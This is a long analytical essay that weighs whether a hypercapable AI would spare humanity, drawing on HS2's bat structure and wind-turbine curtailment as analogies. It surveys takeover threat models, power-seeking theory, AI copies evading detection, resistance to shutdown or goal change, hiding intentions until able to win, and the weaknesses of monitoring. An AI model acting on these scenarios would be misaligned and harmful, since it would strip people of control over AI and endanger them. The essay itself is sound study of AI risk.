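Natural England (2024) replied that it had not required this structure or any other, and that HS2 Ltd's own ecologists had identified the need for one more than ten years earlier. Both accounts are partly right, because HS2 Ltd chose the design but the design had to satisfy the law. Thompson's claim about the evidence went too far. The company's 2013 environmental statement recorded Bechstein's bats crossing the route and warned that steady losses over several generations could harm the species nationally. This was a forecast, and it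 cannot be tested yet because the trains are not running.

*HS2's Bat Mitigation Structure*, published by CIEEM, the ecologists' professional institute, defends the decision. Its author is HS2 Ltd's head of natural environment, so it is an insider's case, but he cites outside reviews. In 2021 two government departments and Natural England reviewed the problem from first principles and found no better solution that would meet the law and cost less. The engineering firm Arup reviewed the shortlisted designs and favoured the one now under construction. He adds that weaker protection would have risked legal challenges and further delay. This is good evidence that HS2 Ltd found a sensible way to obey the law, but it doesn't settle whether spending £95 million to obey it is a good use of money.

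Critics question whether the bats needed so much help. The blogger limbostructure, in *Bat Tunnel Returns*, notes that the recorded population of Bechstein's bats has grown by more than 1,000 per cent, and complains that Natural England attributes this to better recording. The agency may well be right, but Murphy and colleagues report an estimate of 21,600 bats in England, with a range from 10,200 to 55,000. They put a favourable population at 28,000, so the actual number could be well below or well above that.

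The transport minister Hendy (2025) told Parliament in *Bats* that abandoning the structure before the law changed would breach the conditions for legally operating the railway.

### Turbines and culls

Wind turbines kill far more bats. *Efficacy and cost of acoustic-informed and wind speed-only turbine curtailment* cites estimates of hundreds of thousands to more than a million deaths a year in North America. It names turbines and white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease, as the leading causes of bat deaths there since 2000. Wind capacity in the United States grew from about 2.5 gigawatts in 1999 to more than 105 in 2019, and forecasters expect over 400 by 2050. As in Hawking's story about ants and a hydroelectric scheme, the deaths are a side effect of a project that many people admire.

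Wind farm operators can prevent many bat deaths cheaply. Most of the deaths happen on nights when the wind blows at less than 6 metres per second. A modern turbine usually starts to generate at 3 or 4 metres per second, its cut-in speed, but its blades may still spin in slower winds. Operators can "feather" the blades, turning them to catch as little wind as possible so that they barely move. They can also raise the cut-in speed, a measure called curtailment, so that the turbine stays idle in light winds that carry little energy.

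In an early trial, Edward Arnett and colleagues tested curtailment at a wind farm in Pennsylvania in 2008 and 2009. Each night they assigned turbines at random either to run normally or to start only at a higher wind speed, and searchers looked for dead bats on the ground below. Curtailment reduced deaths by 44 to 93 per cent, for a loss of at most 1 per cent of the year's output. Later work broadly agrees. *Toward solving the global green–green dilemma* reports these averages from a review of such studies:

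| Measure | Fall in bat deaths |
|---|---|
| Feathering below the normal cut-in speed | About a third |
| Raising the cut-in speed by 1.5 metres per second | 40 per cent |
| Raising it by more than 2.3 metres per second | More than 63 per cent |

Feathering barely affects a turbine's annual output, while curtailment in temperate countries lowers it by about 1 to 4 per cent. More elaborate schemes that use temperature data or detect bat calls can reduce this loss.

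Suppose a turbine sells 8,000 megawatt-hours a year at £50 each and kills ten bats. If curtailment cuts its output by 2 per cent and halves the deaths, the owner gives up £8,000 a year to save five bats, or £1,600 a bat. The structure at Sheephouse Wood costs about £790,000 for each year of its design life. To match the hypothetical turbine's cost per bat, it would have to prevent nearly 500 deaths a year, more than the whole local population of Bechstein's bats.

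Yet operators use curtailment inconsistently. In 2015 the American wind industry's trade association adopted a voluntary practice that covered only the cheapest step, feathering below the normal cut-in speed during the autumn migration. In Germany, Christian Voigt and colleagues reported in 2022 that old turbines were running without curtailment, even though European law protects the bats they kill. Many operators therefore decline to make a sacrifice of a few per cent. The decision rule predicts this behaviour from an agent that gives bats little or no weight, though we can't tell from it how the operators feel about bats.

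The government of Mauritius killed bats deliberately, because fruit growers blamed the Mauritian flying fox, a large native fruit bat, for eating their lychees and mangoes. The species was legally protected, so Parliament changed the law in 2015 to allow culls, and the government killed tens of thousands of bats that year and the next. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the global list of threatened species, reclassified the bat as endangered in 2018. The ecologists Vincent Florens and Cláudia Baider later found that the culls had not raised the growers' profits. The bats competed with the growers for fruit, so the growers expected to gain from getting rid of them, as did the imaginary crew that feared disease.

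### What made the difference

Cost did not decide these cases, since the turbines kept running on calm nights, when stopping them would have cost little, while the trains at Sheephouse Wood were given an expensive structure to protect bats. Enforceable law explains more. HS2 Ltd could not legally operate its railway without satisfying Natural England, whereas a voluntary code leaves the choice to the turbine's owner. The old railway beside Sheephouse Wood, which closed to passengers in the 1960s before the present laws existed, had no such structure. HS2 Ltd adds that the slow, infrequent freight trains of later years were much less dangerous to bats. But the German turbines show that a law doesn't protect bats from existing turbines if nobody applies it to them.

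The law in turn depended on people who cared enough to look for the bats. Nobody had recorded a Bechstein's bat in Buckinghamshire until 2009, when surveyors found a single male. Local enthusiasts and professional ecologists then spent years trapping bats, fitting them with radio tags and mapping 57 roosts where females raised their young. Without that work, HS2 Ltd might not have known it had a problem. Visibility probably matters too, because a known colony beside a famous railway attracts lawyers and journalists, while few people look for dead bats in the fields under thousands of wind turbines.

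Usefulness to humans mattered less than one might expect. None of the three licence tests depends on whether a species is useful, and nobody justified the structure at Sheephouse Wood by the insects that its bats eat. Harm to humans mattered a good deal in Mauritius, where the bats lost their existing protection because they eat fruit.

### Two readings of the record

On the hopeful reading, these cases show that a stronger species doesn't always disregard a weaker one. The bats near Sheephouse Wood can't vote, sue, pay or retaliate, yet a government-owned company is spending £95 million to keep trains from hitting them. The usual version of the sewer story leaves such cases out. If people can restrict themselves like this for animals that offer them so little in return, then the powerful can care about the weak, and a hypercapable AI might too.

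Sheephouse Wood is famous because it is unusual, though, so it is a poor guide to how people usually treat animals in the way of a project. HS2 Ltd calls it the only structure of its kind on the line. The Wildlife Trusts count 83 species in England protected under the same regulations, about 0.1 per cent of the country's species. A colony of rare mammals in a rich country with an active conservation movement is close to the best case for an animal in the way.

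On the darker reading, the bats are safe because of how humans settled a dispute among themselves. Some people wanted a railway, others wanted to keep the bats, and the second group had won laws that the first had to obey. The bats did not help make those laws and cannot stop humans from changing them.

The Planning and Infrastructure Act, which became law in December 2025, lets some developers pay a levy instead of assessing and offsetting the damage at each site. Natural England (2025) explains that it will pool the money and spend it on conservation through Environmental Delivery Plans. Pooled money might well save more animals than a single expensive structure. But a developer that can afford the levy no longer has to find a way to work around the local bat colony.

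It is unclear how far this will apply to bats. While the Act was a bill, the Department for Transport (2025) wrote that it would offer ways to protect species "(including bats) differently", and promised to assess the proposals against the circumstances at Sheephouse Wood. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *New Nature Restoration Levy and Environmental Delivery Plans in England and Wales*, the scheme covers only nutrient pollution, water and air quality. A May 2026 letter from the department, summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Transport* (2026), describes extending the scheme to bats as a possible later step, which ministers would consider only after reporting to Parliament on the first plans.

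Other changes are smaller or still undecided. Natural England's *Smarter planning and licensing systems delivering better results for bats and people* (2026) says the agency will explore more flexible surveys and off-site compensation. CIEEM's *Government responds to the Fingleton Review* reports that in March 2026 the government rejected the most far-reaching cuts to environmental rules that the review, which covered nuclear regulation, had considered. The government has also announced a review of Natural England's future, and Tann's *Save Natural England* reports that opposition parties want to abolish the agency. Bats have mostly kept their protection so far, but whether they continue to have it depends on arguments among people.

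Both readings fit the facts. On the hopeful one, a powerful agent protected a weak one at great expense, so power alone doesn't necessarily lead to indifference. This doesn't make an AI likely to protect people, because that depends on whether it would have comparable values. On the darker reading, the bats were safe because HS2 Ltd answered to courts and a Parliament that could stop its trains, even though its chairman thought the structure absurd. People might lack that protection. If the fifth premise is true and an AI can prevail over every human institution, no human court could stop it. People would then need the AI itself to care about them, or some other power strong enough to restrain it.

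## Where an AI's goals would collide with human needs, and whether it could prevail

A repair crew comes into conflict with bats because the bats roost in the stretch of pipe the crew has to repair. The fourth premise is true only if a hypercapable AI and humanity would need some of the same things, or people would stand in the AI's way. Bensinger and colleagues describe three possible sources of conflict: the AI could take resources that people depend on, its industry could make the planet uninhabitable, or it could remove people because they threaten its plans. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gives much the same list in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes that the AI gives no weight to people and considers only what would follow.

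### Land, energy and matter

People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures. An AI that built and ran more computers, for whatever purpose, would need land, metal and electricity. The more farmland it covered with solar panels, the less food people would grow, and they could starve even if nothing attacked them.

Soares adds that living things store energy. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The same area of bare ground receives that much energy every ten days, so over time sunlit land would be worth far more to the AI than the plants, animals and people on it. The AI could also freeze Earth without touching it, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere).

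Soares argues that an indifferent AI could exploit both Earth and the asteroids, as long as exploiting Earth yielded more than it consumed. He is replying to the objection that the AI could mine asteroids and leave people alone, since Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's matter and energy. The decision rule implies the same as his reply when the weight is zero.

A further reply is that the AI would start on Earth, where the mines, factories and power stations are, and could not reach an asteroid until it had built rockets. Its early growth would therefore compete with people even if its later growth did not. Early resources could also speed up everything that followed. Soares mentions sending probes to other galaxies, which are steadily moving out of reach as the universe expands. An AI whose goal was better served by every extra galaxy would lose something by any delay, but one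 that only had to prove a single theorem would have no use for galaxies.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the energy in the biosphere is a "rounding error", and guessed that keeping Earth fit for people would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. An AI might accept that delay if it cared even slightly about people, but not if it were indifferent to them.

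### Damage to the human habitat

Christiano finds it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial activity would kill people. That scenario is also closer to the sewer story, where the harm is a side effect. Bensinger and colleagues suggest that if an AI built factories that could copy themselves, their waste and heat could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

An AI that kept increasing its energy use could threaten people through heat alone. In rough terms, people use about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Six doublings of human energy use would add more than 1 per cent to the heat Earth absorbs, enough to warm it by roughly 2°C. Thirteen doublings would add more heat than the Sun does and raise the average temperature by more than 50°C.

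If the AI's industry doubled every week, thirteen doublings would take three months. The most recent doubling of human energy use took about forty years, and nobody knows how fast automated factories could copy themselves. The calculation also depends on a source such as nuclear fusion or sunlight collected in space, because panels on the ground mostly capture energy that would have warmed Earth anyway. An AI could avoid much of the damage by moving the industry that releases the most heat off the planet, but it would have a reason to do so only if it cared about the damage or suffered from it.

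### People as a threat

People could also interfere with an AI's plans by switching it off, changing its goal or building a rival. In an example from Bensinger and colleagues, an AI is trying to move a ball up a hill, and people who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. Switching the AI off or giving it a different goal would leave the ball at the bottom, so the AI has a reason to prevent both, even if it has no fear of death.

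Soares gives the most weight to the possibility of a rival AI. If people have just built one superintelligence, they may build another with different goals, and he thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill people than to watch them forever. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that such an AI would have enough resources to assign several superintelligent police to every human being. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost completely safe from people with few resources.

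This motive is therefore strongest in an AI with only a narrow lead over people, since it might lose to them. People would hardly threaten an AI that could prevail easily, so a stronger case for the fifth premise weakens this reason for conflict.

Christiano considers a fight between AI systems the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. An AI with no competitors might lose very little by waiting a few days, but in a war the side that moves a few days sooner may take most of the resources. Two contractors competing for all of a city's sewer work might refuse to wait for bats, even if both were fond of them. Soares doubts that such fights would last, because he expects one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. Another possibility in the same discussion is that several AIs would agree to divide the resources and exclude people from the agreement.

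### Carlsmith's argument about control

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* focuses on the struggle for control. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, and he estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
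| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

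These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith published that figure in April 2021, called it highly unstable, and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

The argument rests on weaker assumptions about the AI than the comparison with bats does. The systems need to surpass people only at some important tasks, and they need not have any use for human land or bodies. People might lose all power and still stay alive, although their survival would then depend on machines they could not overrule. But the third and fourth steps rely heavily on instrumental convergence, since they concern systems that seek power as a means to some other goal.

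### From having a goal to seeking power without limit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Such agents will probably pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

Only the third leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the usual evidence supports little more than the first. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

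This is a good objection to treating every misaligned AI as dangerous. As Thorstad points out, an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The objection is weaker if the third premise of the bat argument is true, because an AI that gave people no weight would lack the concerns that restrain the bank customer.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents would seek power. In the best-known attempt, from 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues counted the possible goals that favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent can end up in any of four states, one of which is being switched off. If we assign each state a different reward at random, being switched off has the highest reward only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, the agent does better by staying on.

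Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose the agent can also enter a world of a hundred harmless states, such as counting sheep, from which it can never return. By the same counting method, nearly every agent would go there. If the method is sound, people have an easy way to make AI harmless. But if real agents would treat all hundred states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they would choose, which also undermines the original result about being switched off.

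#### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy those desires. Every world has the same expected number, numbers above and below that expectation are equally likely, and each world's number is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

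If there are only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, Sia is more likely to prefer options that leave less to chance. (This result also assumes that the random numbers follow a bell curve.) The value of a gamble is an average over many worlds, so it usually falls somewhere in the middle. A certain outcome is more often very good or very bad, so it is more often the best available. The effect can be modest. In one illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

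Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of decisions. In many situations Sia tends to preserve its present desires, because a later self with different desires might choose something that Sia doesn't want. It also tends to keep further choices open. For example, Sia might be able to take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others on later days. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so Sia waits the other nine times.

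A bias towards keeping choices open doesn't always favour survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if it survives. The bias can favour roulette, despite the one-in-six chance of destruction, because it leads to more choices. Killing everyone also wouldn't necessarily leave Sia with more choices, since other agents create many of the decisions it faces. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or more resources. The three biases offer at best weak support for the idea that a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

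Critics complained that none of the examples includes an action much like gathering resources. Gallow answered that the aim was to prove results about every decision that Sia might face, not about one model. Even the bias towards preserving desires is now disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

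#### Tarsney's ranges of outcomes

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence. He also gives an agent random goals, but these concern only final outcomes. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, including every probabilistic mix of them.

Suppose one position lets an agent do everything that another does, and something more. The first can't be worse for any goal and may be better, so an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the agent's possibilities in every direction, it is strictly better for almost any goal, and the agent will take at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a surviving agent can always do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened without it. Money,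 energy and computers also extend an agent's possibilities, though they fit this pattern less exactly.

The two philosophers disagree partly because Sia may care about how it reaches a result, while Tarsney's agents care only about the result. An AI that loves calculating the digits of pi, for example, might not want to interrupt the calculation to seize power, even if it could calculate faster afterwards. Real systems could be of either kind, but training that rewarded results regardless of method would probably make them more like Tarsney's agents.

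Tarsney also proves that power doesn't always give a clear prediction, because different forms of power suit different goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One form of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets the agent make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it makes one more likely |
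|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are good | 100% | About 92% |
| Hard to please: one outcome is good | About 11% | 25% |

Anyone who knew nothing about the agent's goals could not predict which form of power it would choose.

The uncertainty shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for such an agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. An AI with a realistic chance of gaining that power would therefore find it attractive, unless it had to give up a great deal to try or its prospects were already excellent. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky, Tarsney thinks we may learn little from instrumental convergence.

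The fourth premise therefore depends partly on the fifth, because an AI that could take control of everything has more reason to try than one that would probably fail. But one agent can gain power without others losing it. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so accommodating that each could have chosen any topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Seeking power means disempowering others only when the parties want different things and won't give way.

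Neither philosopher shows that real AI systems will have random goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make this point about Gallow's model and add that both sides should look more closely at the goals training is likely to produce. The content of a goal can matter more than any general tendency. Gallow observes that an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk. The argument that an AI with a goal will seek power without limit is most convincing when the AI has an open-ended goal, cares only about results, and stands a good chance of winning.

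### Capability without an agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can avoid building such an AI without giving up what it could do for them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he describes intelligence as a resource, like electricity, rather than a creature with its own plans. A "hypercapable world" is one where people can design, make and deploy complex systems on an enormous scale. It does not have to contain a hypercapable AI in the sense of the first premise.

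Drexler models his proposal on large human organisations. No one person understands every part of a mission to the Moon or controls the whole of it. In his version, several AI systems propose competing plans, and others look for faults in them. People choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised systems then carry out separate tasks, each with a limited budget and authority. Other systems check the results so that people can revise the plan. Replacing any of these systems with a more capable one should make the whole work better without putting one agent in charge.

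Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but he argues that high capability doesn't require such a goal. A system with a job to finish on time and within budget does better by using fewer resources. Animals evolved to survive, but developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. In the sewer story, the city would have excellent pumps, surveyors and tunnelling machines, but people would still decide where to dig.

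The parts might conspire, so Drexler would give them opposing roles, different training and limited communication. A system proposing a plan would then have critics and monitors with no stake in its success. This could make conspiracy difficult, but only if the monitors can recognise a bad plan and don't share the same hidden fault.

An AI can have a goal, in the sense of the second premise, without having feelings. Critics such as Cashmore and Ball object that machines lack drives such as hunger, ambition or fear, and so would have no reason to want to take over anything. But Stockfish, a leading chess program, captures its opponent's pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an everyday example in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*. Someone might ask an AI assistant to get a great television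 for a great price, and want it to find unexpected ways of doing so, including negotiating with sellers.

This reply refutes the claim that only a feeling creature could be dangerous, but it doesn't refute Drexler's claim. Stockfish plays for checkmate and then stops, and it doesn't plan for anything outside the board. An assistant that buys one television and waits for its next instruction is much closer to what Drexler describes than to a paperclip maximiser.

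People may not keep to such limited tasks. Developers want agents that can work for long periods without help, because these can replace more human labour. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn a language model into an agent by giving it internet access and other tools. They add that training on complex tasks might produce goal-directed behaviour even if nobody intended it. By early 2026, agents were working inside the leading AI companies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested a way to assess the risks from the agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

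Drexler can answer that most of these agents still perform tasks that people set. But running a company for ten years is also a task, and a much harder one to limit clearly. His design gives good reason to doubt that the second premise is inevitable. But the premise would be false only if nearly everyone capable of building a hypercapable agent chose not to, and an agent that worked faster without human approval at each step would have obvious commercial appeal.

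### Whether an AI could prevail

Bensinger and colleagues ask us to imagine, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do and never stop working. Each week, these scientists would get through almost two hundred years of thought. Bensinger and colleagues expect them to defeat humanity as easily as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century, because their technology would be far better.

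Physical work would still slow down an AI that thinks fast. Bensinger and colleagues admit that a car 100 times as fast would not let anyone shop for groceries 100 times as fast, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. A new weapon or medicine likewise needs materials and tests. The researchers reply that such an AI could find ways to run fewer tests by relying on careful simulation, as the designers of space probes do. It could also use very small machines that work faster than human-sized ones, though nobody can say how much delay would remain even then.

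In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people. He estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could afterwards run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If the copies cooperated against humanity, they would be like a hostile country with a very large and skilled workforce. They could earn money, recruit human allies and buy or build more computers. Bales and colleagues call this advantage in numbers "supernumerosity".

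However, the copies would need to share a goal and coordinate without being detected. At first, they would also run on computers in buildings that people owned, and people could cut off the electricity. The copies could do a great deal, but they would have trouble seizing a country whose government could shut them all down. Their chances would improve if they copied themselves to computers that nobody was watching, or if people came to depend on them too much to turn them off.

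In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace doubts that greater intelligence brings an overwhelming advantage. Much human power comes from cooperation and from knowledge accumulated over centuries. A person also gains power through money, allies and a reputation for honesty, none of which comes automatically with intelligence. An AI might have to compete with large groups of people who had their own powerful AI tools, rather than with unaided individuals.

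Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, also argues that being more intelligent than another species is not always enough to dominate it. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

These examples don't show that an AI would be safe, since it could obtain most of what made people powerful. It could learn from the written record of human knowledge, form organisations with copies of itself and use human technology from the start. Trust is harder to obtain, but people may grant it to any system that has been useful for years. Grace's objection is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would win because it was somewhat cleverer than a person. But the first premise specifies an AI more capable than every human organisation, and the objection mainly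 gives reason to doubt that anyone will build one soon.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A system might plan a military campaign brilliantly but have no weapons, money or network access. They recommend focusing on what AI systems can reach, with measures such as limited permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting world events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, an AI would find it harder to convince the people who control its access to give it more.

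People can refuse to connect an AI to a power station, but they often have reasons to connect it. Bales and colleagues note that people may voluntarily give AI power because it does useful work, as when armed forces let it control drones. Competition makes it harder to refuse. A company that requires a person to approve every action may lose business to one that doesn't, and each further connection makes the AI more expensive to switch off. Limits on an AI's power could protect people for a long time, but only while institutions keep enforcing them against their own short-term interests.

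A commenter on Soares's essay raised the possibility that the first AI to try to destroy humanity will be too weak to succeed. A failed attempt could persuade governments to act before a stronger system existed. Bensinger and colleagues expect a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could win, but a weaker system might misjudge its chances. People would still have to recognise the attempt and agree on a response.

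### The position in late 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic report*, a guide on the forum LessWrong, the document covers three dangers: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On the first, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low as of July.

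METR examined that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It had less confidence in the company's safeguards and in the training meant to give the models good goals. METR called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples withheld from the public version also led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

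According to METR, people are safe from these models mainly because the fifth premise is still false. The companies are working to make the models more capable, and every gain weakens that protection.

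## Whether sparing humanity would be cheap enough to happen

An AI that could defeat every human institution might still let people live, because killing them would gain it little. Critics who raise this objection can accept all five premises but doubt that an AI that overrides human interests would go on to kill everyone. They argue that a hypercapable AI would command so much energy and matter that it would spare people even if it gave their lives very little weight.

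Christiano made the best-known version of the objection in his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humanity would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. So even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more to an AI than the extra resources. Christiano complained that Soares had hardly discussed whether an AI would have such a preference.

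### Earth's share of the Sun

The usual illustration is an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and has to decide whether to leave a gap for Earth. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πr², where its radius r is 6.37 × 10⁶ metres. By the time sunlight reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², where the distance d is 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth's share is therefore

πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

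or one part in about 2.2 billion.

To apply the decision rule, let the Sun's whole output be worth 1 to the AI, and let H be 1 if humanity survives and 0 if it dies out. The AI leaves the gap if w, the weight it gives H, is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same share of the imaginary £1.5 million sewer repair would be less than a tenth of a penny to spare the whole colony of bats.

But a gap in the collectors would not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the collectors would eventually turn the energy they caught into heat. If they orbited inside Earth's path and gave off this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much heat from them as from sunlight, and would become too hot for people. Directing the waste heat elsewhere would slow the AI down, as would moving hot industry off the planet.

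For an AI that wants to reach other galaxies before they move out of range, delay is the main cost. Waiting one year loses very roughly one part in several billion of everything the AI could ever obtain. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gives rough estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and in his replies to readers:

| What the AI preserves | Cost to the AI |
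|---|---|
| Earth, without catastrophic damage to the environment | Probably less than a year's delay, or about a billionth of its eventual resources |
| People, in shelters on a ruined Earth | Probably less than a month's delay, or well under a billionth |
| People's minds, as computer emulations | Perhaps a trillionth |

Even preserving Earth would be worthwhile to the AI if it valued doing so at about a billionth of everything it could ever obtain.

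### A small weight or a small share

A billionth of the galaxies within reach might still be an entire galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* therefore objected that caring slightly about humanity doesn't mean giving it a small share. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1 per cent of it on apples.

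The decision rule gives the same answer when the weight is constant and the goal has no limit. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival as highly as the energy of one star like the Sun. It would leave the gap for Earth, which would lose it less than a billionth of that energy. But it would refuse a delay that lost it a galaxy, because the galaxy is worth a hundred billion times as much to it as humanity.

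Greenblatt replied that he meant an AI that would devote a billionth of its resources to people however much it had. He thinks humans show that such motives exist, since even fairly utilitarian people, who aim at the greatest total welfare, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. But that refusal looks more like a rule against killing than a slight concern for people's welfare. An AI with such a rule would be much safer than one that cared slightly, but it is harder to see how the rule would arise by accident. Greenblatt accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason of its own to include humans in that arrangement.

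### The billionaire and the $77

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking a superintelligence to leave the gap with asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77. Arnault had about $170 billion, so $77 was the same share of his fortune as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky expects him to refuse, because being small doesn't make a sum worth giving away. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money after about two billion gifts, and he could spend it on far more than two billion things.

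This is a sound reply to the people Yudkowsky was answering, who expect an AI to spare humanity just because the solar system is large. Wind-farm owners who won't give up a little output to save bats illustrate the same point. But the comparison doesn't show that an AI would give human lives zero weight. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that almost everything depends on that condition. Christiano's objection is about what the AI would want. He claimed that even a faint motive to spare humanity would be enough if doing so took few resources, not that the small sacrifice was itself a motive.

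Yudkowsky's argument also requires some AI to want all the sunlight, though many might be content with a few gigawatts. He replies that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. This is a good reason to expect developers to keep making more persistent and ambitious systems, but it is weaker evidence that any of those systems would want to enclose the Sun, since companies are paying for ambition in particular kinds of work.

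### How hard it would be to instil slight care

Soares argues that an AI would probably give people zero weight. In his view, making an AI care even a tiny bit about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem". If so, developers who failed to align an AI would probably also fail to make it care slightly about people. But his essay on why an AI would kill people offers little support for this. In it, he refers readers to the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only what is possible, and to the fragility of value, the idea that getting a small part of human values wrong can ruin the result.

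*Niceness is unnatural*, another essay by Soares, discusses the origins of human kindness in more detail. People can often tell when someone wants to make a deal without caring about the other party, so it helps to care in a way that others can verify. Kindness would then depend a good deal on the social conditions in which humans evolved, which AI training doesn't reproduce.

In a separate exchange of comments with Soares, Christiano answered that training has its own pressures towards kindness, because developers reward models for treating people well and the models learn to imitate humans, who are often kind. He also estimated that humans, the only known example of a highly intelligent species, devote more than a millionth of their resources to the preferences of weaker creatures. He thought it strange to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind. In his comments on the first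 essay, he could see the chance that an AI would care slightly about humans being as low as 50 per cent, but not 10.

Soares's stronger point is that an AI might care slightly about something like humans but prefer an improved copy to the people who exist. He compares this to people who decide to preserve the environment but remake it to end wild animals' suffering. One reader of Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that satisfies its fondness for people by running crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. An AI's slight concern for human interests would protect people only if it applied to real people and to roughly what they want.

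Christiano thought this made kindness sound more delicate than it is. In his view, someone who tries to help a weaker creature and finds that it would consider the help as bad as death will normally try something else. Soares said the exchange had made him think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them.

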